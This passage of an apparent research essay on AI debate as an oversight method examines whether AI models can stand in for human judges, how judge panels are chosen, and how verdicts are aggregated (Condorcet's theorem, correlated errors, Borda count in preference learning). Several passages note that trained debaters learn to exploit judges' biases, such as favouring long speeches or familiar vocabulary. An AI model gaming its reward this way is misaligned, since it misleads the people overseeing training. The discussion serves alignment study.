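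A simulation can go wrong in this way even if every guess is sensible. In the earlier Footbridge example, support was 40% in one country and 60% in another. If a model must give one answer per person and knows only their country, its best guess is always "no" for the first country and "yes" for the second. Simulated judges would then always agree with judges from their own country and disagree with those from the other, whereas real judges disagreed almost as often within a country as between countries. Nationality would explain all of the variation among the simulated judges, compared with 4% among the real ones.

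Asking for probabilities instead of single answers helped the models match the overall distribution of opinion, and they came very close on the American questions, but they still exaggerated the differences between groups. The models also predicted individuals poorly. On questions about values in 63 countries, their single answers were 14 to 22 points less accurate than a simple table of the most common answer among people with the same background. Larger models exaggerated group differences at least as much as the smallest one did, so newer models won't necessarily solve the problem.

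Describing each simulated person in more detail can make them too similar to one another. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added details such as education and decision style. In one model, the average distance between the internal representations of different personas fell by almost 60% as details were added. On the self-driving car dilemmas from the Moral Machine, another model's simulated groups tended to disagree slightly less where the real groups disagreed more (correlation of about −0.30).

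One study finds exaggerated differences and the other finds that they disappear. This could easily be because models rely on stereotypes when a profile contains an obvious clue, such as party loyalty, and give a generic answer when it contains many weak ones. In either case, the simulated disagreements would not match those of real judges.

### Do models change their minds for the same reasons?

A stand-in for a human judge also has to respond to arguments as a person would. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used posts from a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. They asked eight models to play the original poster and judge 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. The models misjudged 41% to 46% of the replies, while guessing would misjudge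 50%. The models agreed with one another much more than with the original posters.

Predicting what will change a stranger's mind is hard, and other people might not do much better, but the models' errors were systematic. People responded more to replies that brought in new material and to confident language. The models' predictions favored replies that stayed close to the original post, and gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. The mismatch was about the same for claims about values as for claims about facts. A debater trained with such a judge would learn to repeat the judge's vocabulary and cite authorities, even where a human judge would want a new consideration.

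*Human-like moral judgments* found that models could match people's moral judgments while attributing different motives to the person they were judging. If a debate revealed new evidence about those motives, the model and the people might no longer agree. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of healthcare decisions, reports that models matched people at some stages of their moral reasoning but differed from them on the decisions with serious consequences.

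Training on human data can reduce some of these differences. For a benchmark called *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 2,788 Americans discussing controversial topics in groups of four, and then built an AI "digital twin" of each participant. The twins moved further towards their partners' opinions than the people did. The spread of private opinions within a group, measured on a six-point scale, fell by 0.34 among twins based on one Llama model and by 0.10 among people. After the researchers trained the model on other groups' conversations, the spread among the twins fell by 0.06. Training also helped on topics the model had not seen, but the twins still did not change their opinions quite as people did.

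### Where AI judges are useful

AI judges are well suited to pilot tests before a researcher pays human judges. The researcher can use them to find confusing questions, check whether swapping the order of the speeches changes the winner, and see whether debaters have started to exploit obvious weaknesses in the judging, such as a bias toward long answers. The AI verdicts can also help the researcher guess which debates might divide people. Because AI judges can all agree on a debate that divides people, the human study should also include some debates on which they agreed.

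On factual questions, AI judges may be good enough to provide some of the rewards in training, as long as developers keep checking them against known answers. On contested moral questions, developers can only compare the AI judges' verdicts with those of the people the judges are supposed to represent, so some of those people have to judge the same debates.

Researchers could test this with data from the crossed study of 40 people and 30 debates. They could write a persona for each participant, run the personas on the same transcripts, and compare how often judges disagree within and between groups. They should also compare which judges change sides after which debates, since the final totals could match despite large errors about individual judges. Each new model would need its own comparison, because results so far vary widely between models.

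AI models currently can't replace people for measuring how much verdicts depend on the judges, since simulated judges can make opposed groups look far more divided than they are. They are even less suitable for studying how debates change judges' values, because an AI judge usually starts each transcript with the same parameters and no memory of the others, while a person carries the effects of earlier debates into later ones.

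## Who should sit on a panel of judges?

If people have to judge the debates, a developer must decide which people to ask. A panel is a group of judges who see the same debate and whose verdicts the developer combines. Replacing one judge on a panel of three can reverse the panel's verdict, as it would on paid kidney donation if a judge like Ben replaced Ana.

A developer could choose panel members because they judge well, because they represent a population, because the decision affects them, or because their moral outlooks differ. Real schemes usually combine these reasons, but each reason would often lead the developer to choose different people.

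### Skill at judging

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges". They were thinking of the superforecasters in Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. Superforecasters stayed accurate for years, so luck is a poor explanation. Their ability came from particular methods and improved with practice and teamwork. Brief training in probability still helped ordinary forecasters a year or two later.

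The best reason to choose judges for skill is that debaters learn to exploit a panel's mistakes. If the panel gives extra credit for long speeches, debaters will make longer speeches, even though nobody's moral values favour length.

But forecasters can be scored once the event happens or fails to happen, and no event will show whether a judge was right about kidney sales. Irving and Askell suggested starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know, then moving towards value-laden ones. They didn't know whether judging ability carries over from one subject to another. Expertise often doesn't, but they thought the ability to evaluate arguments might.

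Even if it does, a factual test only shows how well someone rates the strength of arguments. Ana and Ben could both get full marks on factual debates and still reach opposite verdicts on kidney sales, so the developer couldn't use their marks to choose between them.

Some tests of skill need no answer key. Irving and Askell suggested comparing a candidate's verdicts with those of other judges, experts, or people who had more time to think, but warned that any filter needs careful scrutiny in case it biases the choice of judges. For example, suppose 60 of 100 candidates would allow payment for kidneys, and the developer keeps only those who agree with the majority. The panel would then be unanimous, and the developer might take this as a sign of its quality. Testing candidates on many questions would make the effect less extreme, but people with unusual values would still tend to get the lowest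 scores.

Screening for open-mindedness carries a similar risk. Suppose a questionnaire asks whether people should be ready to give up any belief when the evidence goes against it. A devout candidate may think of her faith and answer no, while a secular candidate may think of her beliefs about diet and answer yes. Yet both might be equally willing to change their minds about the supply of kidneys. Concern for purity is closely linked to religion, so this question could remove many of the people who care most about the sale of body parts.

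Watching who changes their vote after a debate doesn't solve the problem. Carla's vote would change easily because her score is close to zero, but Ana and Ben may respond just as much to each argument without changing their votes. A fairer test would measure how far candidates' ratings move on factual questions, including some where the evidence is awkward for the left and some for the right.

Developers can also check whether a candidate gives the same verdict when the speeches come in a different order, and whether she can restate the losing side's case to its supporters' satisfaction. These tests would probably screen out a careless judge, but a dogmatic one might pass, so they work better as a minimum requirement than as a way to rank candidates.

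The research agenda in UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* shows how much the case for choosing judges by skill depends on having correct answers to check them against. It proposes experiments on pooling several raters' judgments, letting raters discuss them first, and giving less weight to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. It lists "moral blind spots" as a source of systematic error, and assumes that each AI output has a quality that someone could know in principle. That assumption is reasonable for computer code, but for kidney sales, someone would first have to decide whether Ana's low concern about the sale of the body is a blind spot.

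Researchers at the institute recognise the difficulty. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision: limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, lack of expertise, biased judgement and, as a separate item, "plural and contested values". Better judges could reduce most of these, but skill can't settle whose values should count. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues also write in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that values "evolve over time". A panel that a developer chose for its values might therefore not keep them.

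### Representing a population

If nobody has special authority on contested moral questions, it seems fair to give everyone an equal chance to judge them. The verdict of a representative panel also estimates what the whole population would think if it heard the debate.

Governments already use such panels, called citizens' assemblies, on moral questions. Ireland put a ban on abortion into its constitution in 1983. Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* recounts that public opinion had shifted by 2016, but even fairly progressive politicians had long avoided the subject. An assembly of ordinary people broke the deadlock, and Ireland legalised abortion in 2018.

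A simple lottery over the population would work if everyone invited accepted, but in practice some groups accept much more often than others. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes how organisers deal with this. They gather a pool of volunteers, who report features such as their age and sex. An algorithm then picks from the pool a panel that meets quotas for those features.

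Quotas make volunteers' chances of selection unequal. Suppose 80 of 100 volunteers are over 45 and 20 are younger, and a panel of ten needs five from each group. A younger volunteer has a 25% chance of a seat and an older one about 6%. With many overlapping quotas, a poorly designed algorithm can leave some volunteers with almost no chance. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents algorithms that meet the quotas while keeping individual chances as close to equal as possible. Organisers had already used one of them to select more than 40 assemblies.

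A panel can meet its quotas and still leave out a moral minority. Suppose a town's adults are 25 younger women, 25 younger men, 25 older women and 25 older men. Only twelve of them, all older women, believe that selling part of a body is wrong whatever the benefits. A panel of eight must have four women and four men, and four younger and four older people. Four younger women and four older men would meet both quotas, but nobody on that panel would hold the minority view. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) makes the general point that proportional seats for women and for young people don't guarantee proportional seats for young women.

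If the organiser required two people from each of the four groups, there would still be a 26% chance that neither of the older women held the view. If three of the twelve objectors were in each group, the chance of a panel without any of them would be 35%, about the same as in a lottery without quotas. Quotas on age and sex make a moral minority more likely to be represented only to the extent that its views correlate with age or sex.

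A larger panel helps more. Forty people drawn at random from a large population would include at least one member of a 12% minority more than 99% of the time, provided that people in the minority were as willing to volunteer as everyone else. People who distrust AI companies may be less willing.

Organisers can also set quotas for outlook, such as reserving seats for right-leaning voters. But people can misreport their moral outlook more easily than their age, and organisers must decide which differences matter before they recruit anyone. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) describes a study meant to inform that decision. Members of the public see two invented candidates with randomly varied features and choose the one who would better represent them, in the sense of sharing their background, experiences and concerns.

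The strongest objection to representation is that a perfectly representative panel shares its society's prejudices. Irish voters approved an abortion ban by about two to one in 1983 and removed it by a similar margin in 2018. Representative panels in those two years would probably have given opposite verdicts, and if the question has a right answer, at least one panel would have been wrong.

A citizens' assembly's recommendations also usually need someone else's approval, a safeguard that debate panels may lack. Governments have mostly used assemblies to inform policymaking, as *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* explains, and in Ireland voters made the final decision in a referendum. If a panel's verdicts go straight into an AI's rewards, no one else has to approve them.

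### People affected by the decision

People who will live with a decision often know things that others don't, and they have the most to lose from a bad one. A dialysis patient knows what waiting for a kidney is like, and someone who has sold a kidney knows whether the money helped and how the scar healed.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system that lets its users give such people more say. It learns from 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people, to predict how each of the 17,280 raters would judge a new comment. Raters disagreed about whether a comment was toxic at all 35.9% of the time. A user chooses the backgrounds of 12 jurors, and the system draws many juries that match, predicts their ratings and reports the median result. Because it learns from real people's past ratings, it has more information about each person than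 an AI judge given only a description.

Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for a study by Gordon and colleagues, who could analyse 16 of them. Non-White people's share of the juries was 2.9 times their share of the original raters. Ten of the 16 moderators said they had prioritised groups that the sample comments attacked. The juries changed an average of 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions, mostly on more divisive comments.

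That figure probably overstates the effect of the choice of people. The jury system and the standard classifier make predictions in different ways, so some decisions might have changed even with the original mix of raters. Running the jury system with that mix would show how much of the 13.6% came from the moderators' choices.

The main objection is that someone has to decide who is affected, and that decision can settle the verdict. Most dialysis patients might want to allow payment for kidneys, while people in poor districts where kidney brokers recruit might want to forbid it. A developer who gave eight of the 12 seats to either group could largely predict the result. Both groups also have a personal stake, which is normally a reason to keep someone off a jury. Some of those affected can't serve as judges, such as the animals in debates about factory farming.

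Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a user could seat racist jurors, on purpose or by accident, and that a company could use its jury to avoid blame. They want companies to publish who sits on a jury so that outsiders can object, much as American lawyers can challenge a juror's removal as discriminatory.

Developers could also draw on what affected people know without reserving seats for them on the panel. Debaters could quote statements from patients and former sellers, and judges chosen in some other way could decide. This would suit questions where the affected groups mainly have facts to contribute. It would be less convincing where a majority has long ignored a group's interests, because that same majority would decide how much weight to give the group's evidence.

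### Spread of moral outlook

Debaters can ignore the sale of the body almost completely if every judge is like Ana, but they may lose a vote by doing so if Ben is on the panel. Judges who weigh values differently make debaters answer more of the considerations people care about, and let the developer see which verdicts depend on the judge.

To seat such a panel, a developer has to measure the candidates' outlooks. Questionnaires on moral foundations would help, but the candidates' verdicts in practice debates might be a better guide, since they show how candidates weigh considerations after hearing both sides.

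The strongest objection is that a spread of outlooks gives rare views more than their share of influence. Two seats out of eight for the town's objectors would double their influence. Someone also has to decide which outlooks deserve a seat, and few people would reserve one for a defender of slavery. One compromise is to recruit enough people with each outlook to learn how they judge, then weight each verdict by how common that outlook is in the population.

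Varied judges also need varied arguments. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among answers that expressed different values, such as a religious and a secular reply to a grieving person. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 AI models answered the same requests in English, almost all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41% of participants' preferences.

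Judges can't show a preference for a religious answer if none is offered. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. This rose to 60% when they asked the model for four answers "that represent diverse values". They used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, in which 3,603 people made 233,319 comparisons, about two-thirds of them in languages other than English.

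Debaters may have the same blind spot. If neither debater mentions the sale of the body, Ben's score on kidney payments rises from −2.0 to zero and Carla's from +0.3 to +1.5. Ben is still on the panel, but he no longer clearly votes no. A developer who recruits judges with different outlooks should therefore check that the debaters raise the arguments those judges care about.

### How AI projects have chosen people

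Several large projects have chosen people to say how AI should behave. They collected opinions about AI answers, not verdicts on debates, but their organisers faced the same choices as anyone picking a panel of judges. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) presented the PRISM dataset in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked the public to write rules for a chatbot. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public opinion with the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave.

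| Project | People | Where | How organisers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (Kirk and colleagues) | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | English-speaking online workers, with samples matched to the census in the UK and US |
| Collective Constitutional AI (Huang and colleagues) | 1,002 | United States | Matched to the population on age, gender, income and region; had to know of generative AI |
| Collective alignment (OpenAI) | About 1,000 | Living in 19 countries | Mixed backgrounds; had to read English |
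| Community Alignment survey (Zhang and colleagues) | 15,000 | Five countries | Nationally representative samples |
| Community Alignment dataset (Zhang and colleagues) | 3,603 | Five countries | Paid annotators, with a subset balanced on age, gender and ethnicity |

PRISM gives the most direct evidence that the choice of people matters. Participants talked with AI models about topics they picked, often controversial ones, and rated answers from up to four models at a time. Kirk and colleagues then simulated what would happen if different groups chose one model for everybody. Small groups were more likely than large ones to choose a model that the population rated poorly. When the choice was made by 100 people from a single demographic, such as 100 men, people outside that demographic tended to be worse off.

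A group of 100 white participants made choices that were slightly better for the population as a whole than those of a representative 100, but worse for people who weren't white. Average satisfaction could hide this difference. No choice pleased everyone. In the American sample, even the most popular model was people's favourite of the models they saw only 45% of the time.

Model rankings also changed with region. One model rose seven places among participants in Africa, and another fell seven places in Asia. Some of this may be chance, because even random samples of 100 people ranked the best models quite differently.

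In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project compared rules chosen by the public with those of Anthropic's staff. Members of the public proposed rules and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals. The researchers trained one model on the rules with broad support and another on Anthropic's list. About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped, but the public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested and did equally well at mathematics. The two models did not differ measurably in left-right political leaning.

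The screening question in that project could have made the panel less representative. Huang and colleagues excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter produced poor data. They expected little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But quotas on age and income can't fully correct for such a filter. The older and poorer people who pass it may be more interested in technology than others of similar age and income, and their views may differ too.

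*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair, because Huang and colleagues favoured rules that both main opinion groups supported. But a minority too small to form its own group, like the town's twelve objectors, would have had little protection.

OpenAI's participants ranked four possible answers to each of at least five prompts on sensitive subjects. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed with them most often on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes these disagreements suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest after internal review. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what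 they meant.

The participants therefore advised OpenAI, which still made the decisions. OpenAI also looked mainly for preferences the participants shared, and left their disagreements for future research. A panel on contested moral questions would have to start with those disagreements. OpenAI is still investing in this kind of public feedback, according to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*.

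### Which population?

Quotas only make sense once someone has specified which population the panel should resemble. LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that the usual definition of alignment, making AI act in accordance with human values, doesn't specify whose values. Huang and colleagues named American adults as their public and warned that other publics might want different rules.

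For a model that people use worldwide, the mix of countries on the panel could decide the verdict. Suppose 40% of people in one country and 60% in another would allow payment for kidneys. A panel with three-quarters of its seats from the first country would, on average, vote 45% in favour, while one with three-quarters from the second would vote 55% in favour. About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. Allocating seats by world population would give India and China together more than a third.

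A panel that represents only a company's users would leave out many people whom the model's answers affect. For example, a kidney broker and a buyer may have access to the model when the villager whose kidney they want does not. A company might still prefer such a panel because its users ask the questions.

Separate panels for each country would let answers follow local values, which may suit questions about what a country's law should be. But they would also strengthen national majorities. A gay teenager in a conservative country, for example, might hear only the majority's view of homosexuality, although many people elsewhere, and some in his own country, would disagree with it. Moral concerns vary more within countries than between them, so national panels would still be divided on many questions.

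No population of judges is neutral, but developers can publish which one they chose and why, and test whether a different choice would have changed the verdict. If judges recorded their country, background and outlook, researchers could recount the same votes for users, for each country and for the world. A verdict that stayed the same in every count would have a much stronger claim to represent people in general than one that depended on the share of judges from a single country.

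## How should a panel's verdicts be combined?

Ana and Carla vote to allow paid kidney donation, and Ben votes against it. To get a single training reward from their votes, a developer needs an aggregation rule, which turns a panel's separate verdicts into one result. Majority vote is the obvious choice, and the best-known argument for it is a theorem the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

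### Condorcet's jury theorem

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, Condorcet's theorem covers a choice between two answers, a majority vote, and simple assumptions about the voters' competence and independence. Competence means that each judge has the same chance p of picking the correct answer, and that p is above one half. Independence means that one judge being right makes no other judge more or less likely to be right. For an odd number of judges n, the chance that the majority is right is

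P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from n. With three judges this is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), the chance that all three are right plus the chance that exactly two are. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time, a majority of seven 71.0%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. As the panel grows, P approaches certainty.

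When each judge is right less than half the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge, and adding more judges makes it worse. For example, if each judge is right 40% of the time, a majority of seven is right 29.0% of the time. A debate that raises judges' accuracy from below 50% to above it therefore improves a panel's accuracy more than a single judge's. If judges were independent and every question matched the averages in the human experiment by Carro and colleagues (41.3% before the debate and 57.6% after), the accuracy of a panel of seven would rise from about 32% to about 66%.

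The near certainty that the theorem predicts for huge groups is unrealistic. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that it is an artefact of unjustified assumptions, and that competence and independence are in tension with each other. They do defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Judges of the same debate all rely on one transcript. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that shared evidence like this violates Condorcet's independence assumption in courtrooms and many expert panels. Suppose the more convincing debater is on the right side in 80% of debates, and each judge votes for the more convincing debater 70% of the time. One judge is then right 62% of the time, and a majority of seven is right 72% of the time. Even a panel of thousands would be right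 no more than 80% of the time, because it would back the more convincing debater in almost every debate.

Judges can also share weaknesses, such as a liking for long speeches. Researchers measure this with the error correlation ρ, which is 0 when judges' mistakes are unrelated and 1 when the judges are always right or wrong together. In the simplest model, all the judges vote as one with probability ρ and vote independently the rest of the time, so the panel's accuracy is

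ρp + (1 − ρ)P.

If seven judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority verdict is right 71.0% of the time when the correlation between their verdicts (ρ) is 0. This falls to 65.5% when ρ is 0.5 and to 60.6% when ρ is 0.95, which is barely better than a single judge.

Correlations that high appear in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), which audited AI juries formed by asking one model for several verdicts on the same pair of answers and taking the majority. On a benchmark of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, the correlation between a model's verdicts was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because it was right less than half the time with one vote, five independent votes would have lowered its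 accuracy to about 43%. The correlation prevented that loss, but it also removes the gain that more accurate judges would get from extra votes.

Assuming independence led to median errors of 8 and 9 percentage points in predicting the accuracy of such juries on two benchmarks. When Yang and colleagues allowed for correlation, the median error fell below one point. Juries that mixed models also did worse than predicted under independence.

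Drawing a panel from many companies doesn't stop its models from making the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label counted as correct. On the main dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, but it would have been right about 94% of the time if the models' errors had been independent. The best model alone scored 71.8%.

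Kohli converts the average correlation ρ among n judges into a number of effective votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. Adding similar models could raise this to at most about 2.6 (1/0.391). When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes hardly helped, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Ten people provided between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset, although that estimate treats the people as interchangeable.

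In this study, an answer is correct if it matches what most people said, so the models' shared errors are shared departures from majority opinion. A similar panel might unanimously reach a moral verdict that most people reject, and a developer could easily mistake that agreement for strong evidence.

### Panels without a correct answer

Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct answer the main metaphysical assumption of jury theorems. Without a known correct answer on kidney sales, nobody can say how likely Ana is to judge the question correctly.

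The formula still gives the probability that a random panel's majority will match the majority of the population it was drawn from. If 60% of a population would vote yes after hearing a debate, a random panel of seven will produce a yes majority 71.0% of the time. A larger panel matches the population's majority more reliably, whether or not that majority is right.

If moral questions have correct answers, as some philosophers think, a vote might be evidence of what they are. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, compares two simpler kinds of disagreement. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, their opinions are evidence about a fact. If Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling, there is no fact to discover, so they need a fair compromise. A moral disagreement could call for either approach. An AI could also apply a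 moral principle and largely ignore what the people involved think, but this works badly when they disagree about the principle.

Robinson doubts that crowds are wise about moral truths, even if such truths exist. If finding the right moral theory is like finding the right theory of physics, a popular vote would produce a "folk morality" as inaccurate as folk physics. The jury theorem also assumes that judges do better than chance, which nobody can check without knowing the right answers. If the judges share a prejudice that makes them right less than half the time, a larger panel will be wrong more often.

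A developer could still use Condorcet's reasoning on the factual parts of a moral debate, such as how payment affects unpaid donors. A panel chosen for accuracy could judge those parts, and the developer could treat the remaining disagreement as one about values.

### Votes and discussion

Carro and colleagues tested several ways of combining judges on their factual questions. In a confidence-weighted vote, each verdict counts in proportion to how sure the judge says she is. In the discussion conditions, judges saw the debate, answered, talked it over and answered again. The Claude panels mixed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with true and false assigned beliefs. These are the percentages of correct answers:

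| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 | |
| Three people, confidence-weighted vote | 45.8 | 65.3 | |
| People in discussion | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| One person in discussion with two AI judges | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |
| Three Claude judges, majority vote | 50.5 | 53.8 | |
| Three Claude judges, confidence-weighted vote | 52.5 | 55.3 | |
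| Three Claude judges in discussion | 51.1 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
| Three Claude judges, forced to agree | 50.8 | 49.0 | 44.0 |
| Seven judges from mixed AI models in discussion | 61.3 | 58.3 | 64.3 |

The voting and forced-agreement rows count group decisions, and the others count individual answers (only the person's, in the mixed human and AI groups).

Both kinds of human vote were significantly more accurate after the debate (p = .028). Carro and colleagues assembled 72 groups of three afterwards from people who had judged the same debate, so no group actually voted together. In the experiments these people came from, about 59% of individuals answered correctly after the debate, so most of the improvement came from the debate, and voting added perhaps four percentage points. That is close to what the jury theorem predicts for three independent judges. Weighting votes by confidence produced 47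 correct groups instead of 45, a difference far too small to show that weighting works better.

Discussion didn't help people either. Groups of two to four talked about the debate for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy barely changed, but their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1, so a developer would be wrong to take the higher confidence as a sign of better judgment.

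Forcing the Claude judges to agree lowered accuracy the most, by five points overall. The loss came mainly from panels where most judges held the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Some of the loss may reflect the scoring, because Carro and colleagues counted the 4.1% of panels that never agreed as wrong. If all of those panels had started with a correct majority, they would account for about four of the five points.

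The judges were also strongly drawn to the majority's answer. In panels of three Claude judges, those in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Minority judges who were right gave way somewhat more often than those who were wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant.

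Discussion did help the panels of seven mixed models (p = .006), though about half of the gain only recovered what they had lost during the debate. The judges in these panels also had different demographic personas, so we can't tell whether discussion helped because of the models or the personas. Carro and colleagues did not test voting with mixed panels. Expanding the AI panels from three to seven judges brought no significant improvement under any rule, as one would expect if the judges' errors were correlated.

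Conformity would be harder to notice on a moral question. If Ben gave way to Ana and Carla, the developer would see a unanimous panel and have no answer key to check its verdict against. Collecting private verdicts before any discussion would at least record the original disagreement.

### Does confidence deserve extra weight?

In these factual experiments, people's confidence helped predict whether they were right. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for people overall. The AI judges' confidence mostly followed their assigned beliefs. It was about 10 points higher when their answer matched the assigned belief, but only 3.5 points higher when their answer was correct. Judges with a false belief were therefore less confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

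Confidence is harder to interpret on moral questions. A judge may be sure because she has considered the other side carefully, or because she has never heard a good argument for it. Suppose two judges vote to allow kidney sales with a confidence of 45 each, and a third, Ben, votes against with a confidence of 95. Ben wins a confidence-weighted vote by 95 to 90, even though we have no reason to think he is more likely to be right.

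Weighting by confidence would also change what debaters learn. A debater could get a higher reward by making its existing supporters more certain, without persuading anyone new, and judges who understood the rule could exaggerate their confidence to gain influence. The case for giving extra weight to people with more at stake, such as a patient who may die waiting for a kidney, is stronger. But a confidence rating doesn't measure stakes, so a developer who wants to count them should ask judges directly what they have at stake.

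### Majorities that contradict themselves

Even judges who reason perfectly can form an inconsistent majority. Suppose three judges agree that the law should allow payment for kidneys if and only if both poor sellers can consent freely and body parts are the kind of thing a person may sell.

| Judge | Sellers can consent freely | People may sell body parts | The law should allow payment |
|---|---|---|---|
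| Dina | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emil | Yes | No | No |
| Farah | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. The philosophers List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that the problem is not limited to this example or to majority voting. No procedure can accept any consistent set of opinions from each judge, count all judges equally, apply the same rule to every statement, and always produce consistent results.

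A developer who held a separate debate on each column would reward the AI for asserting both premises and denying the conclusion. The developer could instead hold debates only on the premises and derive the conclusion, which would allow payment even though two of the three judges oppose it. Or it could hold a debate only on the conclusion, which would forbid payment, but the AI would not learn the majority's view of the reasons. A debater arguing for payment would want the panel to vote on the premises, and its opponent would want a vote on the conclusion. Splitting a moral question into smaller debates to make it easier can therefore change the verdict.

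*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that the contradiction can't arise if the judges can stand in a row so that, for every statement, all those who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on the other. The majority then agrees with the judge in the middle, whose views are consistent. Dina, Emil and Farah can't form such a row. Dina would have to stand in the middle to separate yes from no on both premises, but only she accepts the conclusion, so the judges who reject it would be on both sides of her. Judges might form a row if they differed only in how left-wing they were, but may not if they also differ in how much they care about purity.

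A similar problem appears when a question has more than two answers and debates compare them in pairs. Suppose the choices are an open market in kidneys, a fixed payment from the state, and a ban on all payment. The first judge cares most about liberty and ranks them market, fixed payment, ban. The second fears exploitation by private buyers and ranks them fixed payment, ban, market. The third thinks payment is wrong, especially by the state, and ranks them ban, market, fixed payment.

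The market beats the fixed payment, the fixed payment beats the ban, and the ban beats the market, each by two votes to one. Condorcet discovered such cycles, and List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, compared the discursive dilemma with earlier results about preferences like these. If the developer runs two debates and sends the winner of the first into the second, the answer that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the schedule can choose the policy.

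### What happens when training pools the verdicts

Developers usually combine comparisons from many people by fitting a model, not by holding a formal vote. The model gives each answer one score u and sets the chance that a person prefers answer a to answer b at σ(u(a) − u(b)). Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when the data don't record who made each comparison, this procedure ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

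In the cycle of three judges, each answer wins one comparison by two to one and loses the other by two to one. The three answers therefore have the same Borda count, and their fitted scores would be equal.

The Borda count can depart from majority rule. Suppose that in a different panel, 60 judges rank the kidney policies with market first, fixed payment second and ban third, while 40 rank fixed payment first, ban second and market third. A majority prefers market to each alternative, but if a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, fixed payment wins the Borda count by 140 points to market's 120.

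| Policy | Against market | Against fixed payment | Against ban | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fixed payment | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Ban | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The fixed payment comes first, although 60% of the judges prefer the market. Without the ban, which every judge considers worse than the fixed payment, the market would have come first, so adding the ban changes which policy the AI learns to favour. If debaters choose their own answers, the pairs will not be random, and the ranking could also depend on which answers they tend to pit against each other.

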